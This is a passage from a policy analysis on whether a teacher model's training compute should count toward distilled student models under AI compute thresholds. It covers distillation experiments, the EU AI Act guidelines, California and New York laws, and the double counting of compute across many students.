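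But the students probably took from R1 only a small part of what its training compute had produced. They had already learned language and general knowledge in their own pre-training. From R1 they learned its way of working through a problem, which R1 had acquired mostly through reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and this stage used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Counting all of R1's training compute toward a student would also add V3's pre-training to the pre-training that Alibaba or Meta had already done for the student.

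A later experiment tested how the same teacher affects students of different sizes. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, used Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, to teach five Qwen2.5 models. For each question the teacher wrote one answer with its reasoning and one without, and the researchers trained separate students on each kind. These are the average scores of the students that trained on the general set of 1.3 million examples, with reasoning included:

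| Model | Maths, open answer | Maths, multiple choice | General, open answer | General, multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 22.4 | 29.9 | 41.3 | 43.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.7 | 56.1 | 60.5 | 65.0 |
| 3 billion | 55.4 | 70.9 | 64.7 | 75.6 |
| 7 billion | 66.3 | 85.7 | 70.4 | 84.2 |
| 14 billion | 74.7 | 90.9 | 74.2 | 90.4 |
| Teacher, 235 billion | 92.1 | 94.6 | 84.4 | 95.4 |

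The 14-billion-parameter student came within about five points of the teacher on multiple-choice questions, despite being roughly 17 times smaller, but was 17 points behind on open mathematics questions. The smallest student scored less than a quarter of the teacher's mark on the same mathematics questions. Counting the teacher's full training compute would add the same amount to all five students' totals.

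A student's performance depends on how the developer uses the teacher as well as on the student's size. On open mathematics questions, the 3-billion-parameter student trained on the teacher's reasoning scored 55.4, while the 14-billion-parameter student trained only on the teacher's answers scored 53.6. But training on reasoning made the smallest student worse at general multiple-choice questions, where it scored 43.5, against 49.6 for the version trained on answers alone. Every student in the main comparison learned from the teacher, so the scores don't show what an undistilled model would have achieved.

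*Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, September 2026) does include that comparison. In the method it used, the student writes an answer to a problem and the teacher supplies its own probability for each token of that answer. Bao, Li and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and made a teacher at each size by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They then paired every teacher with a student of every size, which gave 25 combinations, and tested them on 6,300 held-out problems.

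The smallest student got 40.8% right with the 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with the 7-billion one and 37.7% with the 14-billion one. A model of the same size scored 39.8% after reinforcement learning without a teacher. The biggest teacher, which itself scored about 87%, therefore left the student about two points worse off than having no teacher. Large students did better with larger teachers. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 77.7% with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with a teacher of its own size.

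When a student and teacher were the same size, the student's best score was within half a point of what direct reinforcement learning achieved. The formula Bao and colleagues fitted to all the pairs treats any teacher larger than its student as if it were the student's size, because making the teacher larger than that helped little and sometimes hurt. These were single runs in one subject, with teachers and students from one model family, so a different kind of teacher might give a different cut-off.

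Bao and colleagues disagree on one point with the Apple study, in which Busbridge and colleagues found that only the teacher's loss mattered, not its size. Bao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student with each of two teachers. The student reached 73.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher that had done only a tenth of its reinforcement learning and scored 66.0%. It reached 77.5% with a fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 63.6%. The two studies used different kinds of training, so both results may be right in their own settings. Neither gives any reason to expect the teacher's total FLOP to predict the student's ability.

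### Limits on what the student can take over

One objection to counting all of a teacher's training compute toward its students is that a student's size and training data limit what it can learn from the teacher. The teacher's compute therefore gives at most a loose upper bound on the ability the teacher passes on.

Theory supports the claim about size. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) mathematically analyzes a simplified case in which a student learns to sort items into two classes from a teacher's labels. A low-capacity student learns only the part of the teacher's knowledge that it can represent. Any further knowledge in the teacher doesn't affect the student, so extra compute spent training the teacher presumably wouldn't either.

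There is similar evidence for models that work with images. In *ViCuR* (2026), a study of distillation for visual questions, one student gained 4.80 points on a set of geometry problems when it served as its own teacher, but only 3.35 points with a stronger teacher of 8 billion parameters, because the student had become the bottleneck. Size isn't the whole explanation. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its discussion of the Apple results that a student that trains for longer can make use of a better teacher.

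Some of what does get through isn't ability. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) compared students of different widths and found that wider students agreed with their teacher more often, both where the teacher was right and where it was wrong. Agreement on wrong answers grew much faster. A student can therefore resemble its teacher more closely without becoming correspondingly better. (Whether it also picks up the teacher's safety training is a separate issue.)

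The training data also limits what a student can learn, since the student learns only from the outputs it sees. Boizard and colleagues also trained students on mathematics alone. The smallest one that saw the teacher's reasoning scored 8.2 on general open-answer questions, against 31.8 for the version that saw short answers to the same kind of problems. The teacher scored 84.4. Likewise, a firm that trains a student only on a teacher's algebra solutions has no obvious way of giving it the teacher's knowledge of biology. For a law mainly concerned with biological weapons, the teacher's full training compute is a poor indicator of that student's risk.

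The upper bound applies to total compute, including the student's own. It rests on the Apple finding that ordinary training always does better than distillation when the compute budget includes training the teacher. A teacher's ability does not limit its student's. In the experiment by Bao and colleagues, a teacher that scored 39.8% helped a much larger student reach 77.7%, because the student already had most of the ability.

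DeepSeek's experience with small models complicates the objection. If nobody can get a certain skill into a small model without a teacher, the model's adjusted compute could be far above the compute used to train it, because a developer working from scratch would need a larger model to match it. For many students, the ratio of adjusted to actual compute probably lies between the 1.6-fold difference in the Princeton experiment and the huge multiples that full inheritance produces. None of the experiments here tested dangerous skills such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, the skills that worry lawmakers most.

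### A threshold as a filter

The usual reply, which Heim and Koessler and the Epoch AI essay give for thresholds in general, is that the count only has to pick out models for scrutiny. On this view an overestimate is tolerable. If full inheritance flags S and tests show that S is weak, the result is some unnecessary testing. If the rule misses a capable student, the public might get it before anyone tests it.

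Counting the teacher's compute would answer only one of the doubts that Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-writers have about counting compute. Another is that a FLOP spent in one stage of training can raise ability far more than a FLOP in another. They compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which they believe, but aren't certain, OpenAI developed from it through reasoning training. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark. They guess that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Full inheritance would count every operation in a teacher's pre-training and reasoning training equally.

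They also point out that developers spend compute on reward models, whose training may involve generating millions of responses. Finally, a model's ability in use depends on the tools it has and on how much computation it can spend on each answer. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, makes a general model much better at programming by giving it access to other software. Two copies of S could differ greatly in these ways and still have the same count under any rule about training compute.

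The writers would keep compute as one measure among several, with better research into what it predicts and more use of benchmarks and expert testing, though some people would rather measure ability directly. A compute filter also has to let some models through. Counting the teacher's full training compute would flag the smallest students in the two reasoning experiments as readily as the 14-billion-parameter ones, even though the smallest remained weak after learning from strong teachers.

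If the count is only a filter, the exact total matters much less. S's 5.038 × 10^25 FLOP would then indicate only that S had a powerful teacher, which a regulator could learn by asking the developer which models' outputs it had used.

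## What do current laws and official guidance count?

Neither the EU nor any of the three American states with a frontier AI law counts a teacher model's training compute toward its student's total. The EU comes closest, because it counts the compute used to generate training data with the teacher. New York's legislature passed a clause in 2025 that would have covered some distilled models by a different method, but replaced it before the law took effect.

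### What the AI Act leaves open

The AI Act presumes systemic risk when the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but its articles don't define that phrase. The nearest thing to a definition is in recital 111, one of the numbered explanations at the front of the law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties themselves. Recital 111 covers the computation behind any work "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before its deployment. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

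Generation compute therefore counts, including the 2 × 10^23 FLOP that the example teacher T spent writing text for its student S.

It is harder to tell whether T's own training counts, because the word "intended" makes the answer depend on the developer's reasons. A developer who trained T purely to write text for S arguably intended the run to improve S, while one who trained T as a product and only later used it to write text for S intended the run to improve T. If so, the same 5 × 10^25 FLOP would count toward S in the first case but not in the second, and an inspector would have to find out what the developer intended.

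### The April 2025 draft

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, offered a first interpretation in April 2025 in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. The draft counted only compute used for activities that form part of the model's training, such as pre-training and fine-tuning, or that feed directly into it, such as generating synthetic data. It left out work done before the large pre-training run, such as prototypes, small test runs and the search for good settings. It also left out tools that improve a model only when people use it.

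The draft never mentioned distillation. The teacher's training happens before the student's pre-training, which suggests leaving it out, but most synthetic data generation also happens before pre-training, and the AI Office wanted to count that. The teacher's training contributes to the student's only through the text the teacher later generates, so the word "directly" probably excludes it.

Another part of the draft supports that reading. The AI Office allowed reasonable estimates of generation compute because a developer who buys synthetic data, or makes it with another company's model, may not know how many outputs the seller threw away. It didn't mention the much bigger problem of estimating the compute another company used to train its model. If it had meant to count that compute, it would presumably have raised the problem.

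The draft did count earlier training when a model contained the results of that training. If a developer combined several smaller models, or started from existing parameters, the compute used to train them counted toward the final model.

### The July 2025 guidelines

The European Commission answered the question about teachers in the annex to its final guidelines, published on 18 July 2025. The final guidelines also raised the threshold for general-purpose models from the draft's 10^22 FLOP to 10^23, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *EU Commission* (2025).

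The annex uses two definitions of training compute. For the 10^23 threshold, developers count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's own parameters, which for S is 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. For the 10^25 threshold, they count cumulative compute, which includes more and comes to 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP for S. S therefore appears to be a general-purpose model but is far below the threshold at which systemic risk is presumed.

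The Commission says developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. However, its list of exclusions includes the compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation". Without that exclusion, there would be a strong case for counting T's training, since S learned from what T could do. The Commission gives no reason for the exclusion in the annex, although it does give one for leaving out the generation of public synthetic data.

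The exclusion covers only the parent's training, so running the parent still counts. That would presumably include the 2 × 10^24 FLOP T would spend if S learned by matching T's probabilities. The annex doesn't mention this case, but T's forward passes would contribute to S's abilities and aren't on the list of exclusions. By the same reasoning, running a reward model seems to count too, although training one doesn't.

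For synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, the Commission counts the compute for every output the teacher generates, including those the developer discards. In its example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. If S's developer kept one in ten of T's tokens, T would have to generate 10^13 tokens to supply the 10^12 that S trained on, and S's cumulative count would rise to 2.18 × 10^24. If the developer kept only about one token in fifty, generation alone could take S past 10^25.

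Failed experiments are an exception. If a developer tries a way of generating synthetic data, finds that it doesn't work and discards the results, the compute doesn't count. The exception is clear enough when a developer rejects an entire method, but less clear when a developer rejects most of several batches, adjusts the prompts each time and trains on a little of each.

### Copied parents and distilled parents

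The annex treats a parent very differently if the developer copies its weights, because the parent's training then counts in full.

Suppose a developer makes another student of T, called P, by pruning T, which means deleting most of its parameters. P keeps 3 billion parameters, the same number as S, and the developer then trains it on the same 10^13 tokens as S. Because P started from T's weights, its cumulative count is 5.038 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that full inheritance gives S. S started from random weights, so its count is 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP. P is above the threshold for presumed systemic risk, while S is at less than a twenty-fifth of that threshold.

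There are reasonable arguments for treating P and S differently. P started from T's trained parameters, whereas S need not contain any of them. Copying a whole model also transfers everything it learned, including knowledge that no prompt happened to bring out, while a student receives only the teacher's outputs. The experiments on distillation suggest that a small student often acquires only a modest part of its teacher's ability.

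But ability doesn't follow copied weights very closely either. Pruning removes some of what T knew, and further training on T's text may restore part of it. Similarly, Erben and colleagues point out in the study for the Joint Research Centre that merging two independently trained models adds up their compute without increasing their abilities in proportion. Merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would produce one above 10^25 FLOP, even if it were barely better than either of them.

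Erben and colleagues discuss the same problem for mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only some of their parameters and which a developer can assemble from separate models. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would total 10^26 FLOP. They would count only the largest, 10^25, and admit that a developer could use this to hide compute. The AI Office's draft instead gave mixture-of-experts as an example of models whose compute should be added together. The final annex dropped that example but kept the general rule for combined weights.

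A student can have both kinds of parent, as DeepSeek's distilled Qwen and Llama models do. Under the annex, a cumulative count for one of them would include the training of the Qwen or Llama model, the new training and, if the data wasn't public, the compute that R1 spent writing it. R1's training wouldn't count. (For a firm that modifies another company's model, the guidelines also have a separate test based on the size of the modification.)

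### Does a distilled model carry its original's FLOP?

Some legal commentary describes the guidelines as if they contained the full-inheritance rule. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), anyone who transforms a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, for instance by distilling it or by quantising it (storing its parameters at lower precision), must include the FLOP used to create the original. The firm concludes that smaller versions of a general-purpose model are still general-purpose models.

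DLA Piper's version is wrong about how to count compute for distilled models. Section 2.1 of the guidelines, which sets the 10^23 criterion, has no rule about transformed models, and the annex counts only direct parameter updates for that criterion. For the 10^25 threshold, the annex explicitly excludes the training of distillation parents. If a company used T to train a very small student with 5 × 10^22 FLOP of its own compute, the student would be above 10^23 under DLA Piper's version but below it under the annex. It could then be a general-purpose model only if it turned out to be unusually capable.

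The mistake probably comes from section 2.2, on a model's lifecycle. The Commission notes there that techniques such as distillation, quantisation and weight merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it takes a broad view of what a "model" is. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and whatever the provider develops "downstream" of that run belongs to the same model. Work by other companies falls under different rules.

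For a quantised copy of T, the result is much as DLA Piper describes, because the copy is T in another form. For a distilled student, the result depends on whether S's own training run starts a new lifecycle, and there are two plausible readings.

On the first reading, S is part of T, because the Commission names distillation as a technique for developing a model and T's run came before S. S would then have the same legal status as T, which was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the provider would have to include S in its continuing assessment of T's risks. This reading would also cover the hidden teacher, because a company that kept T to itself and sold only S would be selling a version of T, and the presumption of systemic risk would apply.

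On the second reading, S is a new model. The guidelines define a large pre-training run as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds a model's general abilities. S started from random weights and trained on 10^13 tokens, which fits that description. The AI Office's draft had stated that another large pre-training run by the same company produces a distinct model. The final guidelines leave that sentence out. The Commission may have changed its mind, or it may only have shortened the passage.

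The annex's exclusion for distillation parents complicates the first reading because it applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The simplest explanation is that this phrase covers self-distillation. But if S and T are legally one model, the parent also coincides with the concerned model, and a provider could argue that T's training still doesn't count toward S. One could reply that T's training updated the parameters of that one model, and the annex always includes such updates.

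The guidelines don't count a teacher's training compute toward its students, but they may give a student its teacher's status when one company develops both. Neither the compute nor the status carries over to a model that an outside firm trains on T's replies. The Commission could still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models.

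The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, and it might read recital 111 more broadly than the Commission does. The guidelines matter in practice because the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has reserved the right to amend or withdraw them, and the list of exclusions in the annex may change as technology does.

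No revised annex appears to have followed by October 2026. The AI Office published new questions and answers in 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that they cover compute thresholds and models that other companies fine-tune, and it mentions no change for distillation. It also reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those aren't enough. Developers may therefore first learn how the rules treat distilled models in private discussions with the AI Office.

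### The outside experts' test

The study by Erben and colleagues came from a pool of 15 outside experts who advised the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position. It starts from the principle that compute counts unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. Under its two-part test, a computation counts if it updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

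The second part of the test separates work done for one model from work that a developer could reuse for any model. One of the study's examples is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search through possible continuations and about 10^11 FLOP to train on the result. The search used over 500 times as much compute as the training, and all of it counts, because the positions were useful mainly to the version that produced them. The compute T used to generate text for S doesn't count, because another student could use that text just as well.

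The study works through a harder example with Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI. After its main training, the developers improved it with direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to favour the better of two answers:

1. They collected a set of prompts.
2. Several outside models answered the prompts, and so did Tülu as it stood at that point, called the reference model.
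3. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the developers paired good answers with bad ones.
4. The reference model calculated how probable it found each answer.
5. The model in training did the same, and the developers adjusted its parameters according to the difference.

Only the last two steps count. The prompts, answers, grades and pairs could all be used to train another model, but the reference model's probabilities couldn't, because they describe the particular model the developers were training. The two steps took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original training. Tülu's average score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Under full inheritance, if grading counts as teaching, Tülu would inherit the training compute of GPT-4o and of every outside model that wrote an answer.

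The reference model's probabilities were specific to the student because they came from the student's own starting point. The study also counts the soft labels that a separate teacher supplies for a fixed text, though these labels are not specific to the student.

Erben and colleagues discuss the teacher's own training under auxiliary models, which are models that help to train another one. If a teacher or grading model is frozen, meaning that its parameters don't change, they count only the compute used to run it. They make an exception for models that train each other, and count the training of both. This happens in a generative adversarial network, where one network learns to produce fakes and the other learns to spot them. A teacher that kept learning from its student's mistakes would presumably fall under this exception, but the Commission's exclusion for distillation parents has no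 equivalent.

They argue that even a regulator that knew exactly how much compute had gone into every auxiliary model would struggle to work out how much that compute had improved the data. If it could measure the improvement, it would still have no reliable way to convert it into FLOP. This is a good argument against giving a student some calculated share of its teacher's compute. It is weaker against full inheritance, which counts all of the teacher's compute toward the student, so no share has to be calculated.

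Secrecy is a problem for both. The study mentions UltraFeedback, a training dataset built with 17 models, many of which are closed and have undisclosed compute. Applying full inheritance to a model trained on UltraFeedback would require training compute estimates for all 17.

The study and the Commission disagree about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic text. Erben and colleagues would exclude it when the data is reusable, partly because generating such data resembles preparing any other dataset. The Commission followed recital 111, which, as they acknowledge, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

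Their annex of model guidance for regulators lists distillation among the open challenges, because a developer who distils usually has direct access to the teacher's internal outputs, which raises questions that synthetic text doesn't. It also warns against treating a company that generates its own synthetic data differently from one that buys it. Any rule that counted only teachers trained in-house would treat the two differently.

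### American state laws

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Like the EU annex, the definition counts computation used to train the model's own weights.

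Distillation doesn't fit the definition well, because training S doesn't modify T and S has its own original training run. The most natural count for S is its own 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The law lists things the count must include but doesn't say the list is complete, so a regulator might argue for adding T's 2 × 10^23 FLOP of generation compute, though this would make no practical difference to S. Adding T's training would need a much broader reading, since the legislature mentioned earlier models only where a developer modifies them.

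California's law covers the teacher itself if its training used enough compute. Suppose T had taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. T would be a frontier model whether or not the company sold it, because the definition depends on training. A large developer's published safety framework must also cover the risks of using its frontier models internally. So, unlike under the EU's rules, a company that kept T private and sold only S would still have duties for T, though S would remain outside the definition.

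The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had two definitions of a frontier model. The first covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered models made by applying knowledge distillation to a model of the first kind, if the distilled model's compute cost was more than $5 million.

Under this clause, a student model inherited its teacher's legal status, and nobody had to add the teacher's training compute to the student's. The developer needed to know only whether the teacher was a frontier model and how much the developer had spent on the student. The definition of distillation covered only students with capabilities similar or equivalent to the teacher's, which would have excluded many weak students and left room for dispute about which ones qualified.

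The $5 million floor would have excluded most small students. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so $5 million would buy about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. At DeepSeek's figures for V3, $5.6 million for an estimated 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, it would buy about 2.6 × 10^24. S, with 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP of own and generation compute, would cost well under $1 million at either rate, so the clause would not have covered it even if T had been large enough to count as a frontier model. Because computation gets cheaper every year, a fixed dollar floor excludes larger students over time.

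Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The 2026 text replaced the two definitions with one almost the same as California's and dropped the distillation clause and its cost floor. Once the Act takes effect, it won't cover a student model just because its teacher was a frontier model.

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, uses the same definition, so it treats student models the same way. California's yearly review of the definition is an opportunity for anyone who wants to bring distillation back into these laws.

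### The withdrawn export rule

The US Commerce Department also used a threshold of 10^26 operations in an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which it published in January 2025. Part of the rule required licences to export the weights of closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights, that met this threshold.

A control on weights can't do much to stop outsiders from distilling a closed model. A foreign firm could pay to send the model prompts and train a student on the text it returned, without receiving any weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime, so the rule doesn't affect how anyone counts a student's compute today.

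### The industry's position

In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a brief on measuring training compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier fault this voluntary guidance for leaving out teacher models' training and abandoned branches.

Companies that distil their own models have an interest in a low count, but the independent experts largely agree with them on these two points. Erben and colleagues would also leave out abandoned branches and the training of frozen teachers. They describe the brief as a useful baseline that reflects a consensus among several leading developers, but say it needs supplementing before it can fully explain what "cumulative" compute means in the EU's Act.

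### The rules side by side

| Text | Status in October 2026 | What counts | What a student inherits from its teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, recital 111 | In force, as an aid to interpretation | Pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and similar activities | Unclear |
| AI Office draft, April 2025 | Superseded | Training, synthetic data generation, and the runs behind combined or copied weights | Probably neither compute nor status; distillation not mentioned |
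| European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | Not binding, but the basis for enforcement | Own compute for 10^23; for 10^25, also generation of non-public data and the runs behind copied weights | No compute; possibly legal status, if one company develops both models |
| Erben and colleagues, 2025 | Expert advice | Parameter updates and inputs that depend on the model's current state | Neither, unless teacher and student train each other |
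| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Replaced | Operations above 10^26 and compute cost above $100 million | Legal status, if the student's compute cost exceeds $5 million |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act (2026 text), Illinois SB 315 | California's in force; the others apply from 2027 | Original run and later modifications of an earlier model | Neither |
| US export rule, January 2025 | Withdrawn | Operations used to train closed models, above 10^26 | Nothing, as the rule has no effect |
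| Frontier Model Forum brief, 2024 | Voluntary | The model's own training, without abandoned branches | Neither |

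## Is the teacher's compute counted many times when it has many students?

Yes, but this causes an error only when someone adds the counts together. Suppose T teaches ten students, each with the same design as S. Full inheritance adds T's 5 × 10^25 FLOP to all ten counts. Under a law that compares each student's count with a threshold, including T in one count doesn't affect the result for any other. But a total for a company, a country or an energy budget is supposed to show how much computation took place, and adding the ten counts would include T's training ten times when it happened only once.

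### Ten students of one teacher

| | Sum of the ten counts (FLOP) | Compute actually spent (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training T | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Generating text for the students | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Training the students | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Total | 5.038 × 10^26 | 5.38 × 10^25 |

Each of the ten counts is correct under the rule's definition, but their sum is about 9.4 times too high because it includes the teacher's compute ten times.

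For n identical students, the sum is n(T + s)/(T + ns) times the real total, where T is the teacher's training compute and s is one student's own compute plus its generation compute. This factor is about 57 with 100 students and approaches 133 as the number of students grows. The overcount is slightly larger if the list also includes T, as a company's list of its models normally would. The ten students and T then add up to 5.538 × 10^26 FLOP, or 10.3 times the real total.

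The compute used to generate training text can also be counted more than once. If all ten students trained on the same text, T needed to generate it only once, and the real total would be 5.2 × 10^25. The European Commission's present method repeats this compute on a smaller scale, because it counts the compute that generated non-public data toward every model trained on that data. Under that method, the counts for ten students sharing one dataset would add up to 3.8 × 10^24, though generating the text and training all ten took 2 × 10^24.

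### Rules that add compute across models

Neither the EU nor the three American states with frontier AI laws adds up compute across a developer's models. Earlier state bills added up the cost of that compute in dollars.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version the legislature passed that June, imposed duties only on developers that had trained a frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Under the bill's main definition, a frontier model cost more than $100 million by itself, so a developer with one such model automatically met the spending threshold. The total mattered only for a firm whose frontier models were all distilled from other companies' models. If each of these students cost $6 million, the firm would have needed 17 of them to pass the threshold. If each student had inherited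 its teacher's full compute cost, one would have been enough, because every qualifying teacher had cost more than $100 million. The bill prevented this by counting only a model's final training run in its compute cost.

The 2026 amendment replaced the sum with a revenue threshold identical to California's, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Counting a teacher's compute toward its students would have more effect on the sum in the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), as introduced. The bill defines a large developer as one that has developed a foundation model using at least $5 million of computing power and, within the past 12 months, one or more foundation models using at least $100 million of computing power in total. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), a proposal that preceded the law Illinois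 eventually adopted, has nearly the same test.

At the estimate of $7 million per 10^25 FLOP that Erben and colleagues cite, T cost $35 million to train and each student cost about $270,000. A developer with T and two students has spent about $35.5 million, but if each student inherited T's compute, the total would be $105.5 million and the developer would be covered. But at the higher price implied by DeepSeek's figures for V3, T alone would cost about $97 million, so the developer would be close to $100 million without any double counting.

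Inheritance would also weaken the 12-month limit. If the developer trained T two years ago and ten students this year, it spent only $2.7 million on training in the past year, but the students' inherited costs would total about $353 million. Both bills price computing power at the time the developer used it, which fits counting each run in its own year much better than counting an old run again with every new student.

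### International caps and energy budgets

*Keep the Future Human* applies full inheritance under a compute cap without creating this problem. Aguirre's example limits any one training run to 10^27 FLOP. S, at 5.038 × 10^25 FLOP, is at about a twentieth of that limit, and a developer could train any number of students like it because their totals are not added together.

Other proposed agreements have similar limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds that four would prohibit training above a set limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lowest limit matches the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor it above 10^22. Counting only its own compute and the generation compute, S would be a monitored run. With full inheritance, S and every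 other student of T would be banned, however many there were, which may be too strict but isn't double counting.

A budget for a period does add runs together. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) studies "FLOP caps", which limit the operations a researcher or company may use in a given period, after which the allowance can reset. Suppose a company with a yearly allowance of 10^26 FLOP trains T and one student, using 5.04 × 10^25, about half the allowance. Full inheritance would count T's compute twice, bringing the total to 1.0038 × 10^26 and putting the company over its limit. The company would also lose most of its reason to distil, since a small student would use as much of the allowance as another model the size of T.

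Chips that enforce such a budget would avoid the error without a special rule. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes hardware that tracks its own use, halts a run that is about to exceed its authorised limit and produces receipts for auditors. Such hardware would count the 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP of S's training as it performs them. It would not record which model wrote the training text, so a regulator that wanted to count T's compute toward S would have to add it from the developer's paperwork.

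Energy is the clearest case for counting each operation once. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes yearly allowances, in units of power, for the computation that large companies use to run deployed models. Companies could save spare allowances or sell them. The proposal leaves out training, so it would not cover the teacher's training run. If a government extended it to training and counted the teacher's full compute toward each student, a developer with ten students would have to buy allowances for the teacher's training energy with each student, even though that energy was used only once.

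Public databases that follow Epoch AI's customary method don't count a teacher's compute repeatedly, because that method leaves it out of the students' totals. If a database switched to full inheritance, anyone who added up its entries to estimate a country's compute would count the teacher's compute again with each student.

The simplest remedy is to keep two figures for each model: the inherited count, to compare with a threshold, and the new compute used for that model, to include in any total. To total the compute behind a group of models, a regulator would list every training and generation run behind any of them and add each run once. The same repetition can occur within a single model's count when two of its teachers share an ancestor. The itemised reports that Casper, Bailey and Schreier recommend would help because developers would list the compute for each activity separately, so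 an auditor could recognise T's run in ten reports. Dividing T's compute equally among its students would also correct the total, but a developer could shrink each share by adding students, and six would be enough to bring all of them below 10^25 FLOP.

### Ten sets of duties

Even when the arithmetic is right, a developer may have to do the same work ten times. Suppose the EU adopted full inheritance and treated T's ten students as separate models. Each would be above the threshold for presumed systemic risk, so the developer would have to send the European Commission ten notifications, each within two weeks of learning that the model would cross the threshold. Notifications give the compute estimate to two significant figures, so all ten would report 5.0 × 10^25, and the Commission could not use that figure to tell the students apart.

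The developer could contest the presumption for each student, but it would have to supply the evidence, and the duties would continue to apply until the Commission accepted the argument. With ten students, the Commission might have to review nearly the same argument ten times.

A provider must meet some EU duties separately for each model and can meet others once for all its models. The first column of results below follows the Commission's guidelines, and the second follows the AI Office's April 2025 draft, which treated versions of one model more lightly. The entries for notification are inferred from the rule that the duty attaches to a model.

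| Duty | Ten separate models | Ten versions of one model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notification | Ten | One |
| Technical documentation | Ten sets | One set, updated for each version |
| Summary of training content | Ten | One, updated as appropriate |
| Copyright policy | One can cover all | One |
| Risk assessment and technical safeguards | Ten | One, plus new work if a version warrants it |
| Governance measures against systemic risk | Some can cover all | One set |

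Even without full inheritance, the developer would probably have to provide documentation and a training summary for each student, because S's own compute is already above 10^23 FLOP. Full inheritance would add the notifications, risk assessments and safeguards.

### When are students versions of one model?

Ten students that each had their own large pre-training run would be ten distinct models under the AI Office's draft, even if they all had the same teacher.

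The answer changes if the developer pre-trains one small model and makes ten variants by training it further on T's text. The draft had two tests for whether a variant was a distinct model, each set at a third of a classification threshold. For the duties on all general-purpose models, a variant was distinct if its further training took more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For the systemic-risk duties, the draft presumed a variant was distinct only above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A variant that took 10^22 FLOP would therefore need its own documentation but could share a risk assessment with the others.

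The final guidelines apply neither test to a company's own changes. Under their broad view of a model's lifecycle, all ten variants would be one model, no matter how much further training they received. If students with their own pre-training, like S, also count as part of T, then T's notification and continuing risk assessment cover the whole group, and full inheritance adds nothing because T is already above the threshold. If such students count as separate models, full inheritance produces ten notifications.

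A drawback of treating students as versions is that T's test results don't show whether a particular student refuses the dangerous requests that T refuses, though they may give a rough upper limit on what its students learned from it. The draft partly dealt with this by making the need for a new assessment depend on the nature of the version.

### Regulating the developer or the model family

Casper, Bailey and Schreier suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead of individual models. They give the example of two models that differ only by a little fine-tuning and usually but not always behave alike. They leave the practical details open.

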